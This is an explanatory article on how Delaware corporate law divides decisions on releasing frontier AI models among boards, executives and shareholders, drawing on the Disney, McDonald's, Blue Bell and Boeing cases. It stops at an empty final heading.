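# How corporate law divides AI release and safety decisions between boards, executives and shareholders

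## How corporate law divides power among shareholders, directors and officers

A corporation is a legal person that can act only through people, and corporate law determines who may act for it and on which matters. In the United States, these people fall into three groups. Shareholders own the company's stock and elect its directors. The directors, acting together as the board, hold legal authority over the company's business. The officers (the chief executive and other executives, or "management") run the business day to day, using authority that the board or the company's own documents give them. The most important of those documents is the charter, which the company files with the state where it incorporates. The bylaws, a set of internal rules, rank below the charter.

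A handful of companies now develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and each must decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Corporate law has no special rule for that decision. Who may make it, and who may block it, depends on the same rules that apply to decisions about other products, and on each company's charter and bylaws. For most of these companies, Delaware's rules apply, because the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among shareholders, directors and officers wherever the company operates. Disputes go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where specialist judges sit without a jury, and appeals go to the state's Supreme Court.

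### The board and the people who act under it

The basic rule, in section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law (*Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*), is that a corporation's business and affairs are managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A board may therefore manage the company itself, as the directors of a small firm often do, or direct other people who manage it. In large companies, the board directs others who manage. The directors meet a limited number of times a year, many have jobs elsewhere, and they could not approve every product.

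Directors hold their power as a body. The board acts by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, or without a meeting if every director consents in writing. A single director, however senior, therefore cannot order or stop a release unless the company's documents give that director extra power. Delaware courts apply this rule strictly. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley* (2020), Farley was the only director left on a board with three seats, and the bylaws required a majority of the full number for a quorum. The court held that Farley's actions as sole remaining director were invalid, because Farley could not form a quorum at a meeting and could not act alone by written consent instead.

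A board can delegate work to a committee of one or more directors. The committee may use all of the board's power over the business, to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws provide. For companies formed since July 1996, the only exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters on which the statute requires a shareholder vote (apart from electing or removing directors). A board could thus give a safety committee of directors the final decision on model releases. A panel of employees or outside experts may also have power, but only through some other delegation, because it is not a committee of the board.

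The statute covers officers only very briefly. Section 142 leaves their titles, duties, selection and terms to the bylaws or a board resolution. The statute does not list the powers of a chief executive, so chief executives at two AI companies may have quite different authority, and the only way to find out is to read each company's documents.

Shareholders mostly influence the company by choosing its directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any or all directors, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, meaning its members come up for election in different years, shareholders need cause to remove a director unless the charter says otherwise. The charter may also let a particular class of shares elect certain directors, or give some directors more votes than others. Several AI companies have used provisions like these.

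### The decisions that the statute reserves

For some acts the law does name the body that must decide. Mergers come under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, and changes to the charter under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* deals with selling or closing the whole company, and the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* with new shares and payments to shareholders. The main rules, leaving aside exceptions, are these:

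| Act | Part of the board | Part of the shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Merger (section 251) | Approves the agreement and declares it advisable | Adopt it by a majority of the outstanding voting shares |
| Charter amendment (section 242) | Proposes the amendment and declares it advisable | Adopt it by a majority of the outstanding voting shares; a class whose rights suffer also votes separately |
| Sale of all or substantially all assets (section 271) | Settles the terms | Authorize it by a majority of the outstanding voting shares |
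| Dissolution (section 275) | Resolves on it by a majority of the whole board | Approve it by a majority of the outstanding voting shares, or act without the board if all consent in writing |
| Issue of shares already authorized in the charter (sections 152 and 161) | Decides, and may delegate within limits | No vote |
| Dividend (section 170) | Decides, within limits on the funds it may use | No vote |

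The exceptions to shareholder voting can be large. For instance, a company that survives a merger needs no vote of its shareholders if its charter and existing shares stay unchanged and it issues new common stock equal to no more than 20% of what was outstanding. Even where shareholders do vote, they cannot initiate the change. A charter amendment has to begin with the board, as OpenCasebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* stresses, so shareholders who wanted to write a safety veto into the charter would first have to persuade the directors or replace them.

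Releasing a product is not on the list. The closest item is the sale of substantially all assets, which the statute does not define. According to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), Delaware judges look for a sale of assets "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" that is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. A developer that sells access to its model still owns the model, so an ordinary launch falls far short of this test. An exclusive licence of a company's only valuable model would be a harder case.

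A board may let someone else issue stock, but its resolution must fix a maximum number of shares, a time period and a minimum price, and the delegate may not issue stock to itself. Legislators limited delegation where they wanted to, and they set no such limits for decisions about products. By default, the board has power over a release, may leave the decision to management, and need not ask the shareholders.

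AI regulation does not necessarily change this. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems but does not directly regulate their boards, as Montagnani and Passador (2026) point out in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*. But they expect its documentation and human oversight requirements to affect what courts come to regard as sound judgment by directors. Their argument concerns companies that use AI in their own decisions, so it applies only partly to AI developers.

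A company can change the default through its own documents. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* allows a charter to include any lawful provision that defines or limits the powers of directors and shareholders, and to require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action. If a charter required two thirds of the directors to approve each frontier model, management could not release one on its own, and just over one third of the directors could block it. The clause would be hard to remove, because section 242 allows the repeal of a supermajority requirement only by the same supermajority. An ordinary board resolution to the same effect would bind management equally, but the board could withdraw it at its next meeting.

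### Two meanings of "ordinary business"

If the documents do not define a chief executive's authority, it traditionally covers the company's ordinary business. According to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2021), in its summary of the 2020 Chancery decision *Roccia v. Mugica*, an officer has inherent authority over matters in the usual and ordinary course. Any further authority must come from an express grant by the governing body or an implied grant based on past practice. The case concerned a limited liability company. The president and chief executive of a parent entity had tried to remove a member of another entity's board of managers, but the court found no authority to do so in the operating agreement or the employment agreement.

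In *Rainbow Mountain, Inc. v. Terry Begeman* (2019), by contrast, the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected Terry Begeman's argument that the company's president, Jeffrey Begeman, needed a board vote to hire a law firm for it. The bylaws let the president run the business at his own discretion except where board resolutions or the law expressly limited it, and the board had passed no resolution on hiring lawyers. The court found that sufficient, but added that even under the older, narrower view expressed in a 1940 Delaware decision, nothing suggested that hiring lawyers was unusual or extraordinary. A short order about a small matter is a weak basis for a theory of AI releases, but the same method applies to them. The bylaws come first, then any board resolution that limits the officer, and only then the question of whether the act was ordinary.

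That last question has no clear answer. Jenkins (2021), in *The Ties That Bind*, quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who sees "no bright line between ordinary and extraordinary acts" but thinks it reasonable to treat acts that the statute assigns to the board as extraordinary. A chief executive therefore cannot commit the company to a merger alone. A product launch looks ordinary by the same reasoning, especially at a company whose business is selling access to models, and a chief executive who has launched several earlier models without a vote can also cite past practice. A lawyer on the other side would reply that a model with new and dangerous abilities is not just another product. That reply is consistent with Bainbridge's test, which identifies some extraordinary acts without implying that all others are ordinary.

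"Ordinary business" has a second meaning, in federal securities law, and people often confuse the two. Shareholders of a listed company may ask it to put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most such proposals are precatory, meaning they ask the board to act without binding it. Rule 14a-8(i)(7) of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, lets the company leave out a proposal that concerns its ordinary business operations, subject to the test at issue in the Walmart, Apple and BJ's disputes.

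The limit on an officer's authority determines which decisions management can make without the board. The securities rule applies between shareholders and the company, and it determines only what goes on a ballot. The two rules can easily give different results for the same matter. A chief executive might have full authority to launch a model while shareholders are entitled to vote on a proposal asking for a report on its risks. And a company that wins the argument for leaving a proposal off the ballot has not shown that its chief executive could act without the board.

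### How courts treat the decision afterwards

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two main duties, loyalty and care. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely examine the merits of a board's decision. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's own guide to its corporate law, describes the rule as a set of presumptions. If a majority of the directors have no conflicting interest, and the board acts with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it later proves unwise.

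A shareholder who sues therefore has to challenge how the board made the decision. If the shareholder shows that most of the board had a personal conflict, the directors may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company. The shareholder can also try to show bad faith, which includes knowingly causing the company to break the law for profit, or gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful director. In judging carelessness, courts consider how much time the directors had, which information they reviewed and how critically, and whether they took expert advice. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or experts whom the company chose with reasonable care.

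This protection applies whether a board approves a model's release or holds the model back. Either decision is very hard to challenge if the board first read the test results and questioned the people who ran the tests. Owning shares that would rise on a successful launch does not normally create a conflict, because section 144's definition of a material interest excludes benefits that go to shareholders generally. It is less settled whether the same presumption covers officers who are not directors.

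Directors seldom pay damages for carelessness, even when it is gross. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code allows a company's charter to include an exculpation clause, which removes directors' and officers' personal liability for money damages when they breach the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. It also protects officers less than directors, because officers remain liable in claims brought by the company itself and in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. If a reckless launch ruined a company whose charter had such a clause, the chief executive who ordered it could in principle owe damages for gross negligence, while directors who approved it just as carelessly would owe none.

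These rules assume that the board made a decision. Directors also have a duty of oversight, or Caremark duty, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings legal and safety problems to their attention, and to respond to the problems it reveals. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases later applied this duty to product safety, and the Delaware courts confirmed in the McDonald's litigation in 2023 that officers owe it too. Because a breach involves bad faith, an exculpation clause does not cover it.

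### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary company may consider the public, but they must ultimately be able to connect their decisions to the interests of the company and its shareholders. Some AI developers have instead chosen to be public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the public benefit named in its charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

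The test for meeting the balancing duty is lenient. A director satisfies it with an informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could lawfully decide for or against release on the same evidence. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so an exculpation clause can still cover the mistake.

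The intended beneficiaries cannot enforce the duty either. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people because of their interest in the public benefit or an interest that the company's conduct affects. Someone harmed by a model might have other legal claims, but could not sue the directors for failing to balance competing interests. Only shareholders can, and only if together they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. If an AI developer organized as a PBC were worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion in shares while it was private, but only $2 million once it was listed.

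The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, using factual information based on standards the board adopts. It has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. In practice, PBC status mainly gives the board more freedom. Directors can more easily defend delaying a profitable model for the public's sake, but nobody outside the board gains the power to require a delay.

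### How a frontier model reaches release

Developers usually follow similar steps before releasing a model, though the details differ. First, during and after training, staff test the model, often with outside testers, for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. They also look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards it requires and who signs off. They compare the test results with the thresholds in that framework.

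If the model crosses a threshold, or if staff cannot rule out that it has, the framework calls for safeguards. Engineers may train the model to refuse certain requests, add separate systems that screen its inputs and outputs, or tighten security to prevent its theft. They then test whether the safeguards hold. This process can repeat several times, usually under commercial pressure from a rival's launch or a promised date.

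Safety staff or an internal review group then present the evidence and make a recommendation, and a senior executive, often the chief executive, decides whether to sign off on the release. The company may open access in stages and usually publishes a document on the model's abilities and risks. Some decisions come earlier, because employees may be using the model for their own work weeks or months before any customer sees it. A sign-off rule that covers only public launches would miss this internal use.

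Many people take part in a release decision, but few hold a veto, the power to stop a release that others in the company want. A safety team whose advice the chief executive may overrule has only a right to be consulted. Shareholders who can vote out the directors next spring may be too late to affect the model in question. Unless the charter, the bylaws or a board resolution provides otherwise, the board can forbid a launch it learns of in advance, but management might not have to tell the board about it.

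## The Disney case: what a chief executive may decide without a board vote

One of the fullest Delaware rulings on what a chief executive may decide alone arose from the dismissal of Michael Ovitz, president of the Walt Disney Company. Michael Eisner, the chairman and chief executive, dismissed him without a board vote in December 1996, after Ovitz had spent fourteen months in the job. Ovitz left with severance worth about $130 million, and shareholders brought a derivative suit against him and the directors. Chancellor William Chandler tried the case over 37 days and found for the defendants in an August 2005 opinion. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in full in 2006 (*In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*).

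### Hiring and dismissing Michael Ovitz

Disney's previous president had died in a helicopter crash in 1994, and Eisner needed heart surgery three months later, so the company wanted a second-in-command who could succeed him. Ovitz earned $20 million to $25 million a year leading Hollywood's most powerful talent agency, and would not leave without protection in case the new job went badly. Irwin Russell, who chaired the board's compensation committee and was also Eisner's personal lawyer, negotiated the financial terms. Ovitz would get a five-year contract with a salary of $1 million and options on three million shares, plus two million more if both sides renewed. If Disney dismissed him early for any reason other than gross negligence or malfeasance, it would owe him the remaining salary, $7.5 million in bonus for each remaining year and a further $10 million. The first three million options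 would also become exercisable at once.

Eisner and Ovitz signed a letter with the basic terms on August 14, 1995. The letter made the deal subject to approval by the board and its compensation committee, but Disney announced the hiring the same day, and its market value rose by more than $1 billion. The committee met six weeks later for about an hour. It discussed Ovitz for perhaps half of that time and approved the contract based on a summary of its terms rather than the draft. The full board then elected Ovitz president.

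By the autumn of 1996 Ovitz was at odds with the other executives. Eisner asked the general counsel, Sanford Litvack, whether Disney could dismiss Ovitz for cause and avoid the severance, and Litvack advised that it could not. On November 25 Eisner told directors in a private session that Ovitz would be out by the end of the year. Litvack signed the dismissal letter on Eisner's instructions in December. The directors did not see the letter or meet to approve it. Eisner tried to telephone each of them before the announcement, and none objected. Disney paid about $38.5 million in cash, and the options were worth roughly $91.5 million at the time. Some of the options later expired worthless, so Ovitz ended up with $109 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling on Ovitz's Severance Is Upheld*.

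### Did the board have to vote?

The shareholders argued that only the full board, with the compensation committee's agreement, could dismiss the president. They had considerable textual support. Disney's charter said officers would hold office for terms "determined solely by the Board of Directors", and it reserved to the board the right to remove them. The resolution electing Ovitz said the president served at the board's pleasure. Legal treatises supported the general idea that whoever appoints an officer should remove that officer. A stock option plan also gave the compensation committee the "sole power" to decide matters about ending a participant's employment, unless the committee provided otherwise. If the shareholders were right, the directors had neglected a $130 million decision that was theirs to make.

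Another bylaw gave the chairman and chief executive "general and active management, direction, and supervision" over the business and its officers, subject to the board's control. Chandler read the documents together and concluded that the board had a right, but not a duty, to remove officers, and that the chief executive shared that right. The Supreme Court thought the documents could reasonably be read either way, so it looked at how people at Disney had understood them. Directors testified that they believed Eisner could dismiss Ovitz alone, and Litvack testified that Disney had dismissed many officers without a board vote. The court decided the point in Eisner's favour on that evidence.

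Because Eisner could act alone, the directors had no duty to act, so they could not have breached one by failing to meet. No one had to approve the severance when Disney paid it, because the compensation committee had already approved the contract that set its terms. Similarly, an AI company's board that adopts a safety framework under which the chief executive signs off on releases has probably authorized those sign-offs in advance, including any it would have refused if asked.

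The board could still have stopped the dismissal by telling Eisner not to proceed. Chandler explained that a chief executive may act as he or she believes the board wants, but not against its express wishes. As a general rule, though, he wrote that a chief executive need not keep the board continuously informed or seek its authorization beforehand.

Chandler criticized the way Eisner had hired Ovitz much more harshly. Eisner had "stretched the outer boundaries of his authority", told most directors little until the deal was nearly done, and issued a press release that put heavy pressure on the board to accept the deal. None of this broke the law, because no statute, charter provision, bylaw or board resolution restricted his actions. Directors of an AI company would face similar pressure if management announced a launch date and then asked them to approve the model.

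The case should be read narrowly, not as permission for chief executives to do anything the bylaws don't forbid. Every director supported the dismissal, and a court might have read the same ambiguous documents differently if half the board had opposed it. The severance was also small for Disney, which had revenue of almost $19 billion that year. Chandler noted that the head of Disney's film studio could commit nearly $250 million to two films, apparently without asking Eisner or the board, and concluded that the severance was not financially material to the company. The Supreme Court did not decide whether it was material.

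### Is a frontier release an ordinary act?

Disney's bylaws gave the chief executive broad power. A federal appeals court had earlier considered how such grants of power work, and how authority passes further down a company, in a dispute over retirees' health insurance. In 1983 the Curtiss-Wright Corporation changed its retirement health plan to end cover for retirees whose former plant closed. It then closed a plant in Wood Ridge, New Jersey, and ended cover for that plant's retirees. The plan allowed "the Company" to amend it, but the board had never voted on the change, and the retirees argued that nobody with the necessary authority had made it.

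In *Schoonejongen v. Curtiss-Wright Corp*, Judge Seitz (1998) applied Delaware law to trace who had authority to amend the plan. The board could delegate decisions about the plan, and the company's bylaws gave the chief executive general control of the business, including the power to fix employees' pay. The chief executive had then delegated responsibility for benefits to an executive vice president, who approved the change. Nobody had written down that delegation or the approval, and the court criticized the company's record keeping. It still upheld the amendment, because Delaware law allows oral delegation and the evidence of how the company worked consistently supported both the delegation and the approval.

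Besides past practice, a court may infer authority from what an officer needs to do the job. Delaware courts generally uphold a general manager's acts, Seitz wrote, unless they are "unusual" or "extraordinary". The retirees argued that ending their medical benefits was extraordinary and so needed the board's explicit approval. Seitz disagreed, because the board had let management create the plan without prior approval and so would hardly have thought that amending it was beyond management's power. His reasoning did not depend on how severely the change affected the retirees.

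This strengthens the argument that an AI company's past launches make the next one ordinary. Models are to an AI company much what films were to Disney, and nobody suggested that Disney's board had to vote on each summer blockbuster. OpenAI's management, for example, launched ChatGPT in 2022 without telling the board in advance. Harm to retirees did not make the Curtiss-Wright decision extraordinary, so possible harm to the public might not make a model launch extraordinary either.

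But past practice is good evidence only for acts of the same kind. If a board has let management release five models that could not seriously help someone make a biological weapon, it does not follow that the board has agreed to the release of a sixth that can. The company's safety framework might be the best evidence for this view, since a model that crosses one of its thresholds is, by the company's own account, no longer routine. The financial comparison with Disney might also fail, because Ovitz's severance could not have ruined Disney, but a catastrophe caused by a model might leave its developer with liabilities larger than its assets. The board can later withdraw a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but not one whose weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, have been published.

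On balance, management has the better argument for deciding most releases, even commercially important ones, without a board vote. The case for a vote is strongest when a model is the first to cross a serious danger threshold, or when the release is irreversible. Even then, a court would have to extend a test that judges have mostly applied to hiring, pay and contracts. *Curtiss-Wright* would not bind a Delaware court, because it is a federal court's reading of Delaware law. Directors who want a vote on dangerous models would be safer passing a resolution that requires one than relying on the word "extraordinary".

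### Relying on management's safety assessment

A board that does vote can rarely check the evidence itself. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code allows it to rely on others in good faith instead. If the directors rely on an outside adviser, they must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the adviser's expertise.

Graef Crystal, a specialist in executive pay who advised Disney, estimated that the contract would be worth about $24 million a year to Ovitz. He also warned about a proposed $50 million guarantee on the options, and Disney later dropped the guarantee. Crystal did not attend the committee's meeting, and nobody called him, though he was available by telephone. Two of the four committee members knew of his analysis only through Russell and another colleague. Crystal had also not calculated what Disney would owe if it dismissed Ovitz early without cause, which it later did.

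The courts still protected the committee. The members had good reason to trust Crystal, who had worked on similar contracts for Disney, and none knew of anything that made the analysis look wrong or incomplete. Chandler held that any fault in the analysis was Crystal's, not the committee's. The members also had other sources for the missing figure. They knew the value of the options Disney had given earlier executives, and the Supreme Court accepted testimony that a fellow member had shown them spreadsheets of what Ovitz's options might be worth. The Supreme Court said good practice would have been a single document, explained to the committee beforehand, that set out what Disney would owe in every foreseeable situation.

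Section 141(e) does not require an AI company's directors to get a second opinion before they approve a release based on a safety assessment written entirely by management. If the assessment describes the tests, gives the results and comes from people who appear competent, the directors are probably safe from liability even if the testers missed a serious danger, as long as the directors had no reason to suspect it.

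The protection weakens when directors know more than the report contains. A director who has heard that an outside evaluator reached the opposite conclusion, or that staff cut the testing short, can hardly rely in good faith on a report that leaves this out. Directors also take a risk when they rely on a bare assurance. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale for about $734 million after a two-hour meeting, with no documents and only what executives told them. Chandler distinguished Disney's committee partly because it had a written summary and had discussed the hiring beforehand. A board whose chief executive tells it only that "the safety team is comfortable" is closer to the position of Trans Union's directors.

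It is also somewhat unclear whether Section 141(e) fully protects directors with a personal interest in the decision. Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that it should when they reasonably rely on expert advice. This protection does not ensure good decisions. A board that hears only from executives who want to launch may be legally safe but badly informed. The role of experts, as Chandler put it, is to assist the board's decision-making and not to supplant it, so directors may overrule a safety team whether it recommends release or delay.

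### When officers must pass a warning upward

If chief executives need not report everything, and boards may rely on what they are told, the duties of the people who hold the information matter. The Court of Chancery addressed these duties in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). The case concerned David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources from 2015 until the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. His job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace", according to McCarter's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*. Shareholders claimed that he had consciously ignored red flags (warnings of serious wrongdoing or harm) about widespread sexual harassment at the company.

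Fairhurst argued that only directors owed a duty of oversight. The court disagreed, partly because directors depend on officers for timely information. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas, and must address red flags there or report them upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Other officers generally answer only for their own departments, though a sufficiently egregious warning might oblige them to report a problem in another department. Officers, like directors, are liable only if they act in bad faith, so an honest misjudgment of a warning does not breach the duty. The court let the claim proceed because the shareholders had alleged facts suggesting that Fairhurst knew of red flags and chose to do nothing, as Millard, Frank and colleagues explain in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*.

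After that January ruling, the same court dismissed the whole suit on March 1, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. The claim against Fairhurst belonged to McDonald's, and shareholders may bring a company's claim themselves only if its board cannot decide impartially whether to sue. Once the court found that the shareholders had no adequate oversight claim against the directors, the board was free to make that decision. The dismissal left the duty in place, but enforcing it is usually up to the board, which may be reluctant to sue its own executives.

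At an AI company, the duty would most clearly apply to an officer in charge of safety or security. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the planned safeguards did not work, the officer could not in good faith keep quiet and let the launch go ahead. But reporting upward may only mean telling the chief executive, who must then deal with the problem or take it to the board. The chief executive could reasonably believe that a new safeguard had solved the problem, so the directors might never hear of the warning even though every officer had acted properly. Many of the researchers who run the tests are not officers, and the McDonald's ruling did not address what employees like them must report.

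### Writing the line down

Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down who decides what, commonly in two documents. A delegation policy sets out which decisions each level of management may make, often with spending limits that rise with seniority. A list of reserved matters names the decisions the board keeps for itself, typically the annual budget, large acquisitions and loans, and the appointment of the most senior executives.

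Spending limits suit film budgets better than they suit AI models. Training a frontier model can cost enough to need the board's approval, but releasing it afterwards may cost comparatively little. A company that relied on spending limits alone could therefore ask its directors to approve the spending on computers but not the release. To get a vote on safety grounds, the board would have to reserve the release decision for itself.

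The Disney litigation showed that a rule's wording can determine whether a chief executive may act without the board. Disney's charter gave the board the right to remove officers but did not make that right exclusive, and the chief executive had the same power. The Supreme Court said that if the charter had given the power to the board alone, the chief executive would have needed an express delegation. So a rule that "the board may halt any release" leaves management free to go ahead until the board objects, while a rule that "only the board may approve the release of a model that crosses a threshold" makes management wait for approval.

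Even the stricter rule has a weak point, because if management alone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, it also controls whether the board gets to vote. The rule could instead give that decision to a committee of directors, or require a vote whenever testers cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

Directors then have to follow the rule. *Lessons from Disney World* (2005), by the law firm Dorsey, advised companies to make sure their practice matched their bylaws and committee charters. This matters more because the courts looked at the company's practice when Disney's documents were unclear. If a board allowed several dangerous models to be released without the vote its rule seemed to require, management could cite those releases as evidence that the rule was narrower than it seemed.

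All of this is optional in Delaware, but German law makes a list compulsory. A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board. Section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act bars the supervisory board from taking over management, but it requires either the company's articles or the supervisory board to specify types of transactions that need the supervisory board's consent. If the supervisory board refuses consent, the management board can ask the shareholders to override the refusal, which takes at least three quarters of the votes cast.

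The supervisory board can therefore veto anything on the list, but it cannot order a transaction that management does not want. The statute does not specify what goes on the list. A German AI developer could comply by listing acquisitions, loans and property deals without mentioning its models, and its supervisory board then could not veto a release. If management went ahead with a listed transaction without the board's consent, members of management could owe the company damages, but contracts with outside customers would normally remain valid.

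## Blue Bell and Boeing: product safety the board must monitor

A board can leave product decisions to management, as Disney's board left the dismissal of its president to the chief executive, but it must still monitor the risks those decisions create. How closely it must do so depends mostly on a line of Delaware cases about kickbacks at Caremark, ice cream safety at Blue Bell and aircraft safety at Boeing.

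### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

The duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle criminal and civil claims, many of them over payments to doctors who sent it patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice, then settled for some new compliance procedures and no money. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement because the claims were weak, but he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal problems reaches them, and that a serious enough failure to do so could make them liable. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes Allen's view that this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

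The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions by customers running a fraud. The court held that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In practice, plaintiffs who cannot deny that a system existed argue that the directors saw red flags and ignored them. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had compliance staff and regular reports to the board, and the fact that these had missed the problem did not show that the directors acted in bad faith.

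Plaintiffs must show bad faith on either ground, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A poor system is not enough, and neither is a careless or even grossly negligent response to a warning. The claim is therefore hard to bring, but directors who lose may have to pay damages themselves.

Courts nearly always apply the test before any trial. As in the McDonald's suit, shareholders must first show that the board cannot judge the claim impartially. They usually do this by alleging specific facts that, if true, would make at least half the directors likely to be liable. If they succeed, the defendants tend to settle, as they did in Blue Bell and in Boeing's first case, and no court decides whether the allegations were true.

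### Blue Bell: a board that heard nothing

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, makes only ice cream. In early 2015 listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, spread through its plants and into its products, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private investment that diluted the existing shareholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives.

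The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because it took Marchand to be complaining that Blue Bell's safety controls had worked badly, not that the company had none. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in June 2019. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) looked for controls at board level, and the complaint gave good reason to think there were none. The board had no food-safety committee, no process of its own for dealing with the subject and no protocol for management to report to it. It also had no schedule for discussing the main food-safety risks, according to a summary on JD Supra. During a crucial period, management received a series of warnings about food safety, but the board received no material information on the subject.

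The directors argued that Blue Bell followed the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal food regulator. The company had sanitation manuals, inspectors visited its plants, and executives briefed the board on operations. According to *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019), the court replied that nominal compliance with FDA rules did not show that the board was monitoring anything. Managers had to follow procedures for keeping bacteria out of the ice cream, but those procedures did not require anyone to report the results to the directors. A general briefing on operations could leave out food safety.

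The court reasoned that because Blue Bell's only product was food, the company could survive only if customers trusted it. Food safety was therefore "mission critical", and a board acting in good faith would have had some way of monitoring it. Later courts applied the phrase to other compliance and safety risks so central to a business that they expect the board itself to monitor them.

The standard was still low. Directors have wide discretion over how to design the monitoring system, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) attributed the result to "an unusual set of egregious facts". The claim would probably have failed if a board committee had met twice a year to read a candid report on food safety, even if the outbreak had still happened. The case settled in 2020 for $60 million.

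### Boeing before and between the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing had far more elaborate safety procedures than Blue Bell, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified its aircraft, but its directors did no better in court. A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software acting on data from a faulty sensor had repeatedly forced the aircraft's nose down.

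Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the shareholders' suit proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored red flags between that crash and the next.

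Before the Lion Air crash, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and no rule required management to report on it. Executives mentioned it when they chose to, mostly in reports about the business. Boeing's engineers had their own procedures for reviewing safety, but these did not include reporting to the board. FAA certification did not help the directors, just as FDA compliance had not helped Blue Bell's, because it was evidence about the aircraft, not about the board's oversight.

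The first crash, which killed 189 people, was itself a red flag, and the ruling's strongest criticism is of how the board responded. Newspapers soon reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe, and they accepted this without checking it themselves. They treated the crash largely as a publicity and legal problem. The board's first call about it came weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors postponed any internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs, and a second aircraft crashed the following month.

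The shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were falling short. Some of the evidence came from David Calhoun, the lead director, who later told reporters that the board had met very soon after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. According to the complaint, company records contradicted this. Calhoun could describe what a diligent board would have done, so the directors presumably knew what was required of them.

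The case settled in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million from the directors' insurers, one of the largest derivative settlements ever reached. The families of the people who died received none of it, because the claim belonged to the company. Boeing also agreed to have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board and at least three directors with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety. It agreed to set up a safety organization that would report to the chief engineer and that committee, and to stop combining the jobs of chief executive and chair.

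### The door plug case

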